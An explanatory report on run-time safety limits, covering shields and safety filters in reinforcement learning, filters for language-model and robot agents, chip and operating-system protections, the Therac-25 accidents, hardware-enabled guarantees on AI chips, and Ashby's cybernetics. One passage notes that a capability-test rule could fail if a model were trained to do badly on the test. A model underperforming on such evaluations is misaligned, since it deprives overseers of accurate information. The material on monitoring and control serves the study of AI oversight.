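### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions. Early in training it may try almost anything, which is dangerous if it controls a real machine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a *shield*, which prevents the agent from taking unsafe actions. Designers usually compute a shield from a simplified model of the world with a finite number of states, while a safety filter works directly on continuous quantities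 such as distance and speed.

For example, a robot might stand in a long row of numbered cells, with lava in cell 0. It can stay, move right or move left. Staying and moving right always work, but a left move has a one-in-ten chance of carrying the robot two cells instead of one. A left move from cell 1 always ends in the lava, and one from cell 2 does so one time in ten. A left move from cell 3 can at worst take the robot to cell 1, where it can still move right to get away from the lava. A shield that tolerates no risk therefore forbids left moves in cells 1 and 2 and permits everything else.

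*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions above a chosen threshold. In the row of cells, a threshold of 10 percent would permit the left move from cell 2, but a robot that attempted this move 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of ending in the lava. The software's test world also has lava and a slippery floor, but the thresholds there were 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few safety violations. An agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

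Shields depend on correct information about the current state. If the robot's camera cannot distinguish cell 2 from cell 3, the shield has to forbid left moves in both. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses this situation with a shield that assigns permitted actions to sets of possible states. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states the perception system distinguishes, so it can be more practical to compute the shield during operation, only for the sets that occur.

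The same idea works for language models that act in simulated worlds. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one ScienceWorld task, selecting the test object before the thermometer can end the attempt. When the researchers wrote rules against such mistakes into the model's instructions, the model still broke them in 70 percent of ScienceWorld episodes, as often as before. When they turned the same rules into code that blocked the forbidden actions, violations fell to zero and the average score rose by 10.1 points. In WebShop, violations fell from 40 percent to 1 percent.

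A language model wrote these rules from records of earlier attempts, and the researchers checked the rules by replaying those records. The check mattered because rules based only on failed attempts could be far too strict. One early WebShop rule set would have blocked actions in 61.4 percent of the successful attempts. The method covers only six types of rule, so the agent can still fail in ways that none of them describes.

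### Does a policy come to depend on its protection?

When a filter replaces an unsafe command with a safe one during training, the agent receives the reward for the safe result. Training then does little to discourage the agent from proposing unsafe commands. The resulting policy may perform well with the filter and badly without it.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. They tested the agents with and without protection and concluded that agents "sometimes" come to depend on it. Even within a single training set-up, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random numbers used in training. The results in the table come from agents trained under a Simplex regulator, not a filter.

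Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with a barrier-function filter. They trained simulated robots, whose velocity could be set directly, to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, then tested them in 1,000 random environments. In both studies, some agents also received a penalty during training when the regulator corrected them.

| Study and task | Protection in training | Success with protection (%) | Success without protection (%) |
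|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues, pendulum | regulator only | 100 | 100 |
| Same study, docking in two dimensions | regulator only | 92 | 34 |
| Same study, docking in two dimensions | regulator and penalty | 73 | 46 |
| Same study, docking in three dimensions | regulator only | 50 | 44 |
| Same study, docking in three dimensions | regulator and penalty | 89 | 92 |
| Yang and colleagues, navigation | filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
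| Same study, navigation | filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

In the navigation task, robots trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded 51.4 percent of the time. Policies trained with the filter alone therefore performed worse without protection than policies trained with neither. The penalty was mainly what prevented this, since robots trained with the penalty alone succeeded 91.9 percent of the time. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Policies trained with both then succeeded 91.7 percent of the time without protection, compared with 87.6 percent for the penalty alone.

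These results make it risky to remove a shield after training, an option that *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* mentions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that a policy's dependence on its filter does no harm if the filter stays in place. But if the filter fails, a dependent policy may behave especially badly.

Yang and colleagues removed the filter when they moved to a real humanoid robot, because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a run-time filter hard to use. The robot's safety then depended entirely on its training, which had used both the filter and the penalty. The robot steered around obstacles even when an operator directed it straight at them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled.

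*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping a perfect filter in place does not limit how well a safe policy can perform. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The best safe policy uses only safe actions, so the filter never changes what it does. An agent that learns the best policy under the filter therefore performs as well as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in use. Most practical filters are stricter and may block some safe actions that the task needs.

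### Learned barrier functions

Barrier functions are hard to find by hand for a legged robot with many joints, so researchers can instead train a neural network to estimate how safe each action is in each state. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for four-legged robots playing a game in which each tries to reach a line at the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

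The researchers trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. At run time, the filter searches for an action that the network rates as safe and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds no safe action, it uses a learned fallback. The researchers then trained the playing policy with this filter in place and kept the same filter for the matches.

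In simulated tournaments against eight other methods, the resulting robots won 76.5 percent of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0 percent. The violations in the other games show how far a learned filter can fall short of the perfect one in the theory. Four of the rival methods added the same filter only after training, which could hurt performance badly. In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, the best rival won 68.1 percent of its games without the filter and 46.0 percent with it, while its safety rate stayed at about 69 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute such results to training without the filter, because the policy kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting its play.

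They also tested five methods on a real robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. As attacker, the robot trained with the filter reached the line in seven trials and avoided violations in eight. The next best method reached it in five and avoided violations in six. As defender, the robot trained with the filter held off the person in seven trials and avoided violations in nine, compared with six and eight. Ten trials are too few to establish differences this small. Another method avoided violations in all ten trials as defender but lost every one, because its robot crossed the field without challenging the attacker.

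### Filters for robots driven by foundation models

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Adding a barrier function to such a model is difficult because the function needs the position and shape of each obstacle, while the model receives only images of the obstacles. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) assumes the positions and shapes are already available.

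*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that calculates h from camera images. A second model, which interprets images and text, names the object most likely to get in the robot's way. Other software locates that object and encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and h is the distance between the two. The filter then makes the smallest change to the hand's movement that satisfies the barrier condition.

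Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 episodes across 16 simulated tasks with added obstacles. They report that it improved the rate of obstacle avoidance by more than 50 percent and task success by nearly 10 percent. Task success can rise along with safety because a collision may spoil the task. Their proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle assumes that the software has identified the right object and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the object and the hand. The proof covers only one obstacle and does not extend to the rest of the arm.

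Some hazards, such as spilling a drink or pressing too hard, involve more than distance. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a predictive filter for these. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot moved the wrong object by more than 5 millimetres or tilted a carried object too far. The filter simulated the half second of movement that the model proposed. If it predicted a violation, it simulated 15 alternatives from the same model and chose the one with the fewest violations. If none was safe, it also tried two short lifting motions.

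The filter made its predictions with an exact copy of the simulated world and raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of model and benchmark. In one set of longer tasks, the share rose from 70.5 to 94.0 percent, while task success fell from 88 to 83 percent.

A real robot has no exact copy of its surroundings, so Bolla also tested learned predictors. The best one recognised dangerous situations well, scoring 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a predictor that was not given the proposed action scored just as high. The filter has to rank the possible actions in a single situation, and on that task the predictors scored only 0.551 to 0.560. The exact simulator was also sensitive to small errors in its inputs. When Bolla shifted the positions of objects the robot was not touching by a median of 3.18 millimetres, the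 filter lost 70 percent of its benefit on one set of tasks and 34 percent on another.

The filter was also too slow for real use. It needed five to eight seconds when the first proposal was unsafe, while the robot moved for only a quarter of a second between decisions. A simpler version, tested with one of the models, skipped the 15 alternatives and tried only the two lifting motions when the proposal looked unsafe. Its safety rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on the other, so most of the benefit came from the simple fallback. This version still needed an exact simulation.

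## How do chips and operating systems keep programs within limits?

The limits inside an ordinary computer usually need only a clock, a temperature sensor or a table of permitted addresses, whereas a safety filter needs a model of how a robot and its surroundings will respond. These limits work on any program, including a neural network that nobody can fully analyse, but each one misses whatever its single measurement does not show.

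### Watchdog timers

A *watchdog timer* is a circuit that restarts a computer when its software stops sending signals. The circuit counts down from a fixed time, called the timeout, and each signal from the software (a *ping*) starts the countdown over. If the software hangs, the pings stop, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and its steering computer has a watchdog with a 100-millisecond timeout. If the steering program hangs just after a ping, the car travels 30 × 0.1 = 3 metres before the reset. If the computer then needs two seconds to start up, the car covers another 60 metres. To keep the car safe, something else therefore has to steer or brake until the program is running again.

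A shorter timeout reduces the first distance but causes more false alarms. If the program usually pings every 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes 60 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond timeout would sometimes restart a healthy computer at full speed.

A ping is also weak evidence that the rest of the software is working. In Linux, a background program pings the hardware by writing to a special file (Weingel, 2002, *The Linux Watchdog driver API*). The simplest such program just sends a ping every ten seconds, so if it ran on the car's computer, the pings could continue after the steering program crashed. Weingel suggests checking something useful before each ping, such as whether a web server still responds.

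Even if the steering program sends the pings itself, they show only that it keeps reaching the line of code that sends them. If a fault made it steer right in every left-hand bend, it would still calculate an angle every 20 milliseconds and ping on time, so the watchdog would never intervene. The watchdog would also fail to detect a neural network misreading the road markings.

Some watchdogs also fail Anderson's condition that a check be tamper-proof. In the basic Linux arrangement, the watchdog switches off when the background program closes the special file, even if the file closes because the program crashed. Some drivers keep the timer running unless the program writes the letter V before closing the file. A stricter setting prevents the timer from being stopped once it starts.

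### Heat and power

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. The power a chip uses for switching its circuits is roughly

P = C·V²·f,

where V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency and C depends on the chip and its workload. Lowering both voltage and frequency by 10 percent reduces this power by about 27 percent, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. *Thermal throttling* is a feedback loop that lowers the clock frequency when the chip gets too hot.

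The manual for NVIDIA's GPU management tool lists several temperature thresholds. On supported chips, the lowest is a target for the GPU to maintain under load. Above the maximum operating temperature, software reduces the clock frequency. At a higher threshold, the hardware itself cuts the core clock, by a factor of two or more according to NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*. At the highest threshold, the GPU shuts down.

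These thresholds can be close together. In *Support in understanding temperature semantics of RTX 6000 ADA Generation*, a user posted a printout in May 2026 from a workstation GPU with a target of 85 °C, a software limit of 91 °C, a hardware slowdown at 93 °C and a shutdown at 98 °C. If the software fails to cool the chip, the hardware slows it down once it is two degrees above the software limit.

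*Power capping* works similarly but limits power instead of temperature. NVIDIA's *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles* describes controls for the B200, a data-centre GPU rated at 1,000 watts. When several power limits apply to an NVIDIA module, the lowest one takes effect. If an operator requests a 900-watt limit and another limit is 800 watts, an algorithm adjusts the module's performance to keep it under 800.

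The performance lost under a power cap depends on how the cap saves power. In NVIDIA's tests, lowering only the B200's compute clock cut data-centre power by 5 percent and performance by 10 percent. A profile tuned for AI training saved the same power but reduced performance by 1 percent, because it cut power to parts of the system that the job needed less. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on these profiles, reports energy savings of up to 15 percent with performance above 97 percent for critical applications. A data centre with a fixed power supply could then run more GPUs and raise its total output by up to 13 percent.

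Chipmakers also record how often these limits take effect, a kind of figure missing from the public record of Auto GCAS. According to AMD's *GPU violations*, a thermal reading of 50 percent on MI300 and newer data-centre GPUs means the GPU spent half the sampling period at reduced clock speeds. The readings update every 100 milliseconds.

A needless slowdown can be hard to diagnose. In *DGX Spark (Grace Blackwell GB10) Performance Drop*, a user reported in May 2026 that the GPU in a small AI computer was stuck at 15 watts, and blamed an artificial temperature limit of 50 °C. But NVIDIA's manual defines the temperature-limit reading as the number of degrees left before the limit, so a reading of 50 may have meant that the chip was cool and something else was slowing it.

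A chip's heat output and power use depend on how hard it works, whatever the work is for. A GPU can run as hot when training a model to find tumours as when training one to write malicious software.

### Memory protection and privilege levels

Processors keep programs out of one another's memory by translating every address a program uses. For each program, the operating system keeps a table that maps blocks of the program's addresses, called *pages*, to blocks of physical memory. A page often holds 4,096 bytes.

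Suppose a program reads address 8,200. This is byte 8 of page 2, counting bytes and pages from zero, because page 2 starts at 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. If the table maps page 2 to physical page 70, the processor reads physical address 70 × 4,096 + 8 = 286,728. If the table has no entry for page 2, the processor halts the instruction and passes control to the operating system, which usually ends the program. The same happens if the program tries to write to a page it may only read.

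A program that could edit its own table could give itself access to all of memory. Processors prevent this with *privilege levels*. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor rejects instructions that would change the tables. Only the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, runs in the mode that permits those instructions. To open a file or send data, a program has to call the kernel, which checks the program's permissions first.

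This design nearly meets two of Anderson's conditions, since the hardware checks every memory access and user programs cannot change the tables. The condition that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely is much harder to meet. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one computer runs only part of it. A bug in code that runs in the kernel can stop the whole machine, as happened in 2024 when faulty monitoring software crashed the computers it ran on.

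Permissions usually belong to a user account, not to a task. If someone runs a language-model agent under their own account and asks it to tidy one folder, the kernel will let it delete any file they could delete. A separate account with access only to that folder would protect files elsewhere, but the agent could still delete the wrong file in the folder.

### What devices may access

A network card or a GPU can copy data into memory without going through the processor's page tables. Without another check, a faulty card could overwrite the kernel. An *input–output memory management unit* (IOMMU) therefore checks devices' memory accesses against similar tables. If the kernel gives a network card a two-megabyte area, the card cannot write anywhere else, though it can still fill that area with bad data.

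The kernel also controls which programs may use which devices, so a program without access to a robot's motor controller cannot move the arm. But once a program has access, it can send any command that the controller accepts. A speed cap like the one in the watering-can example is therefore still needed between the program and the motors.

### Error-correcting memory and paired processors

Other mechanisms protect a computer from faults in its own hardware. Electrical disturbances and radiation can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *Error-correcting memory* stores extra bits that let the computer detect such errors.

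A simple error-correcting code arranges four data bits in a square, two rows by two columns, and stores a check bit for each row and column to make the number of ones even. If one data bit flips, one row and one column no longer match their check bits, and the faulty bit is where they cross. If both bits in the top row flip, both columns no longer match, but both rows still do. The mismatch shows that there is an error but not where it is, because flipping both bits in the bottom row would produce the same result. Real memory uses a more compact code that also covers errors in the check bits, typically with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data.

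NVIDIA's GPU hardware similarly corrects single-bit memory errors automatically, but detects double-bit errors without correcting them. Newer GPUs can also replace an unreliable row of memory with a spare one. None of this helps if a program stores a wrong number, because the memory will preserve that number.

*Lockstep* processors guard against errors in calculation. Two processors run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch shows an error but not which processor made it, so the system usually stops or restarts. With three processors, the system can accept the result that two agree on. Designers often run one processor a few clock cycles behind the other so that a brief electrical disturbance does not hit both at the same point in the program.

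Lockstep can't reveal a software bug, since both processors run the same faulty program and produce the same wrong answer. For the same reason, it can't reveal that a neural network has mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow.

### Quotas

Operating systems also limit how much of the computer each program may use. On Linux, an administrator can put a group of programs under limits like these:

| Resource | Example of a limit | Effect at the limit | Harm still possible |
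|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 50 ms in every 100 ms | Linux pauses the program until the next period | A dangerous command in the first millisecond |
| Memory | 2 gigabytes | Linux tries to free memory, then kills a process | A leaked password of a few bytes |
| Processes | 100 at a time | The program cannot start another | Damage by a single process |
| Disk space | 10 gigabytes | The program cannot store more data | Deletion of existing files |
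| Network | Two named servers | A firewall blocks other connections | Private data sent to a permitted server |

Quotas work well against runaway programs. An agent that keeps starting copies of a failing script will soon hit the process limit, and other programs can keep running. Quotas do little to prevent harmful actions that use few resources.

A quota can also create a hazard. If a steering program uses up its 50 milliseconds at the start of a period, it can't run for the next 50. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. This is why de Niza and colleagues reserved processor time for their default command in the drone experiment.

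### The Therac-25

All these protections can fail together if engineers trust the same software to run a dangerous machine and to keep it safe. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987, when only eleven of the machines were in use.

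The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-rays required a much stronger electron beam, which struck a metal target before it could reach the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical *interlocks*, which prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe configuration, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied more on software.

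The company's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, prepared a patient for electron treatment but typed "x" for X-ray by mistake. The operator quickly corrected the entry, and the screen showed that the machine was ready. But the software had already treated data entry as complete. One part of the software positioned the equipment for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software could miss an edit made during the eight seconds or so it took to set the magnets.

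When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Its display showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units requested, because the radiation sensors had become saturated and gave a low reading. The operator therefore pressed the key to continue, as was normal after a pause. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator did not know the patient was hurt until the patient pounded on the treatment room door.

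The patient was prescribed 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same sequence of events injured another patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found that fast editing triggered the fault.

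The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients on the Therac-25. At a training centre in Chicago, the machine's fuses and circuit breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students used it. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the settings. The independent circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error was only a nuisance.

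Fixing faults one at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small position switch, changed the design, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. That December, a machine with this change overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington.

The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not be relied on to make the machine safe. AECL eventually added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse, whatever caused the problem. Leveson and Turner advise engineers "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control". *The Therac-25*, Leveson's look back 30 years later, warns that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. Such a backup may fail along with the software it is meant to check.

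An interlock also enforces only the limit its designers chose. If a doctor prescribed 360 rads for a patient who needed 180, a circuit that detects massive overdoses would let the treatment proceed.

*Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) proposes applying the same principle to neural networks by placing a circuit between a network and the motors or switches it controls. The network classifies camera images, and the circuit looks up the result in a fixed table and activates one of a few prewired options. On a factory line, these might be pass, reject, call a person or halt. If the result isn't in the table, the circuit activates a safe default.

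If the circuit works, no output from the network can produce a fifth action. But if the network classifies a cracked part as sound, the circuit will pass the part, and Sudhakar states that the design does not guarantee the right choice. No prototype exists yet.

### Limits built into AI chips

Other researchers want to put limits on the chips that train and run AI models. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a way for countries to prove to one another how they use such chips without revealing their models. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

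The design places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can access the data and instructions that pass in and out, issue signed statements about them, and enforce rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

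For example, countries might agree to train no model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second would reach that limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The guarantee processors would have to combine their counts, because otherwise a developer could split the training among groups of chips. They could then certify that the total was below the limit without revealing the exact number.

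Other possible rules would restrict where chips operate, require a valid licence for large computations, or allow a model to run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. The chip's owner might set the rules, or several countries might have to approve them. The guarantee processor could also block any chip that went three months without a software update, like a watchdog with a very long timeout.

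Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are still a research proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that strong physical security and reliable verification could take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers new chips, additions to existing ones, and changes to firmware or software alone. One option is to use a server's network card as the guarantee processor. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection.

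Petrie and colleagues also discuss several objections. The system would cover only the largest AI projects, because some people would always have access to other chips. A country that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones. A rule that stops training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities could fail if developers trained the model to do badly on the test.

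Another concern is that whoever sets the rules could use them for political ends. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major countries to approve the rules, or using the chips only to verify claims, not to block anything. Requiring approval makes abuse harder but could delay an urgently needed rule. Chips that only verify claims could not stop a violation as it happens.

They expected US export controls to create early demand, and pointed to a January 2025 framework that the US government moved to rescind that May. The Chip Security Act, a narrower proposal introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is now much closer to becoming law. It aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check where chips are: inspections, statements from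 companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

One way to use such signals is to time a chip's reply to a message. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since a busy network also causes delays. The test works only if nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another device.

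The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had privately said the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

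The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require a new mechanism on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would count as such a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a company expecting an inspection could remove incriminating items beforehand, and argues for random or very short-notice inspections.

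The House included the act in its annual defence bill in December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The site cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

### What these limits can measure

Chips and operating systems can precisely measure heat, time, bytes and destinations, but very different actions can produce the same measurements. If an agent that handles a company's payments sends €5,000 to a supplier and then €5,000 to a fraudster, both requests go to the same bank server, contain about the same number of bytes and take about as long. A limit on the amount would not distinguish them either. To block only the second, a monitor would need information about whom the company owes money.

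Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has the same problem. A chip might run a program that searches software for security flaws, but the computation may not show whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. The guarantee processor can distinguish permitted from forbidden uses only when their computations differ. For other cases, they suggest using information from outside the chip, such as inspections, whistleblowers and financial intelligence.

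## Can the regulating layer adjust itself?

The regulators in chips and operating systems follow rules that people set in advance. The human body also keeps its vital quantities within limits, even when food, weather and effort change in ways nobody planned for. When someone runs for a train, the autonomic nervous system speeds up the heart and breathing without a conscious decision. At high altitude, the body slowly makes more red blood cells to keep up its oxygen supply. Physiologists call this ability to keep internal conditions steady *homeostasis*. A machine with the same ability might cope with faults that its designers did not foresee.

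### A machine that changes its own wiring

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built such a machine, the *homeostat*, and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle of each magnet determines the current its unit sends to the other three, which moves their magnets. The machine is stable when all four magnets rest near the centre.

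Switch settings determine how strongly each current acts and in which direction. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they swing further and further out. When a magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a rotary switch in that unit steps to a new position, which changes the settings. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers rather than choosing them for their effects.

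Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it has a fast feedback loop that corrects small disturbances and a slower one that changes the fast loop's settings when a variable leaves its bounds.

In a test with one unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The magnet swung out to its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. After a second reversal, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

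Ashby compared how a homeostat and an ordinary autopilot would behave if their connections to an aircraft's ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, were reversed. The ordinary autopilot would keep increasing any small roll. The homeostat would do the same at first, but once the roll passed a limit, it would try other settings until one levelled the aircraft.

However, a homeostat can detect a bad setting only by using it, so the aircraft would have to survive every failed attempt. A Simplex regulator avoids this by testing a command against a model before the machine carries it out.

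The search can also take too long. Suppose each unit has a suitable setting half the time and all units must have one at once. Four units would then need 16 attempts on average, and 20 units would need about a million. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot with this kind of controller and found that adding units lengthened the search for stability.

Even a successful search finds settings that suit only the conditions at the time. Ashby once joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it found new settings that restored stability. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again. Similarly, a regulator that had adapted to a sticking valve could fail when a technician repaired the valve.

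Ashby proposed that animals learn by ultrastability. In a lecture on the idea, Di Paolo (2006) said it explains adaptation well if organisms face the kinds of disturbance Ashby described, but noted that the mechanisms in organisms were still unknown.

### How many responses a regulator needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby showed a limit on what any regulator can achieve, whether or not it adapts. Suppose a regulator faces 10 distinct disturbances and has 3 possible responses, and that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. Each outcome can then occur at most once per response, or three times in all. Three outcomes can cover at most nine disturbances, so the tenth must lead to a fourth outcome.

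In general, if there are r disturbances and the regulator has c responses, at least r/c outcomes, rounded up, remain possible. This is the *law of requisite variety*. To hold the outcome constant against all 10 disturbances, the regulator would need at least 10 responses.

The speed cap from the watering-can example can handle endless different commands with a single rule because it turns every excessive command into the same speed. The law doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same. Ashby also gives a version for cases where several disturbances lead to the same outcome. If each outcome can occur up to four times under each response, three responses can produce the same outcome for all 12 disturbances. A regulator may not need a single outcome, since all four outcomes in the first example might be acceptable.

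*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the cybernetics site Principia Cybernetica, gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. The bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, but this is normally enough to get it to a favourable place.

The law also applies to information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and a full account of each one's movements would take a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits per letter, so together they can deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the 10 million needed. A monitor that receives only a one-line summary of each hour of an AI agent's work may also receive too little information, however well it reasons about the summary.

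### Does a regulator need a model?

A regulator that adjusts itself might also need to learn how the system it controls behaves. The *good regulator theorem*, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), is narrower than the paper's title suggests, although it looks like a proof that the regulator must learn this.

They call a regulator optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes chooses response A, which leads to outcome 1, and sometimes response B, which leads to outcome 2. Over all states, outcome 1 occurs 70 percent of the time and outcome 2 occurs 30 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. If always choosing A in that state changes the shares to 80 and 20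 percent, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, so the regulator that mixed A and B was not optimal.

An optimal regulator might choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but that adds complexity for no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

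This is a weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that simply copied its input to its output would count as a model, however complex the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity.

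"Good" is a weak term here too. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C). The thermostat counts as good because the temperature hardly varies and so has low entropy, even though the room is too hot to live in.

Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator needs a real model. Information must arrive in at least two parts, and the regulator must store as little of the first part as it can while still making the best decisions. The later information must be able to make any difference in the system's state relevant to those decisions. For example, a robot that looks round a room once and learns only afterwards which object to fetch has to remember where every object is. Wentworth proves that under these conditions the regulator must store exactly what the first part implies about the probability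 of each possible state.

Virgo and colleagues instead count an agent as a good regulator if some set of states lies within the desired limits and the system, once in that set, never leaves it. This is close to the idea of a safe set. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial, such as "anything could be happening", and a speed cap might need nothing more.

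Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*. Informally, a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*). Wonham adds that most formal versions hold only in specialised settings, such as linear systems.

Suppose, for example, that a room loses heat at a constant 200 watts, and its thermostat supplies 100 watts for each degree the room is below the set point. The temperature settles two degrees too low, where the heater supplies just enough to replace the loss. Engineers can remove this error by adding an *integral* term, which keeps raising the heating as long as any error remains. The heating reaches 200 watts and stays there after the error has gone, so the integral term serves as a model of a constant heat loss. If the loss grows steadily instead, this model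 is wrong and some error remains.

A reader of the introductory article *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seems to assume its own conclusion. The article's writer largely agreed, but said that Wonham and others claim the assumptions hold naturally in controllers that work.

### IBM's autonomic computing

In 2001 IBM proposed that large computer systems should regulate themselves as the body does. In *Autonomic Computing*, it warned that some software environments had more than 30 million lines of code and that there would soon be too few skilled staff to look after them. It also conceded that making systems simpler for users would make the systems themselves more complex.

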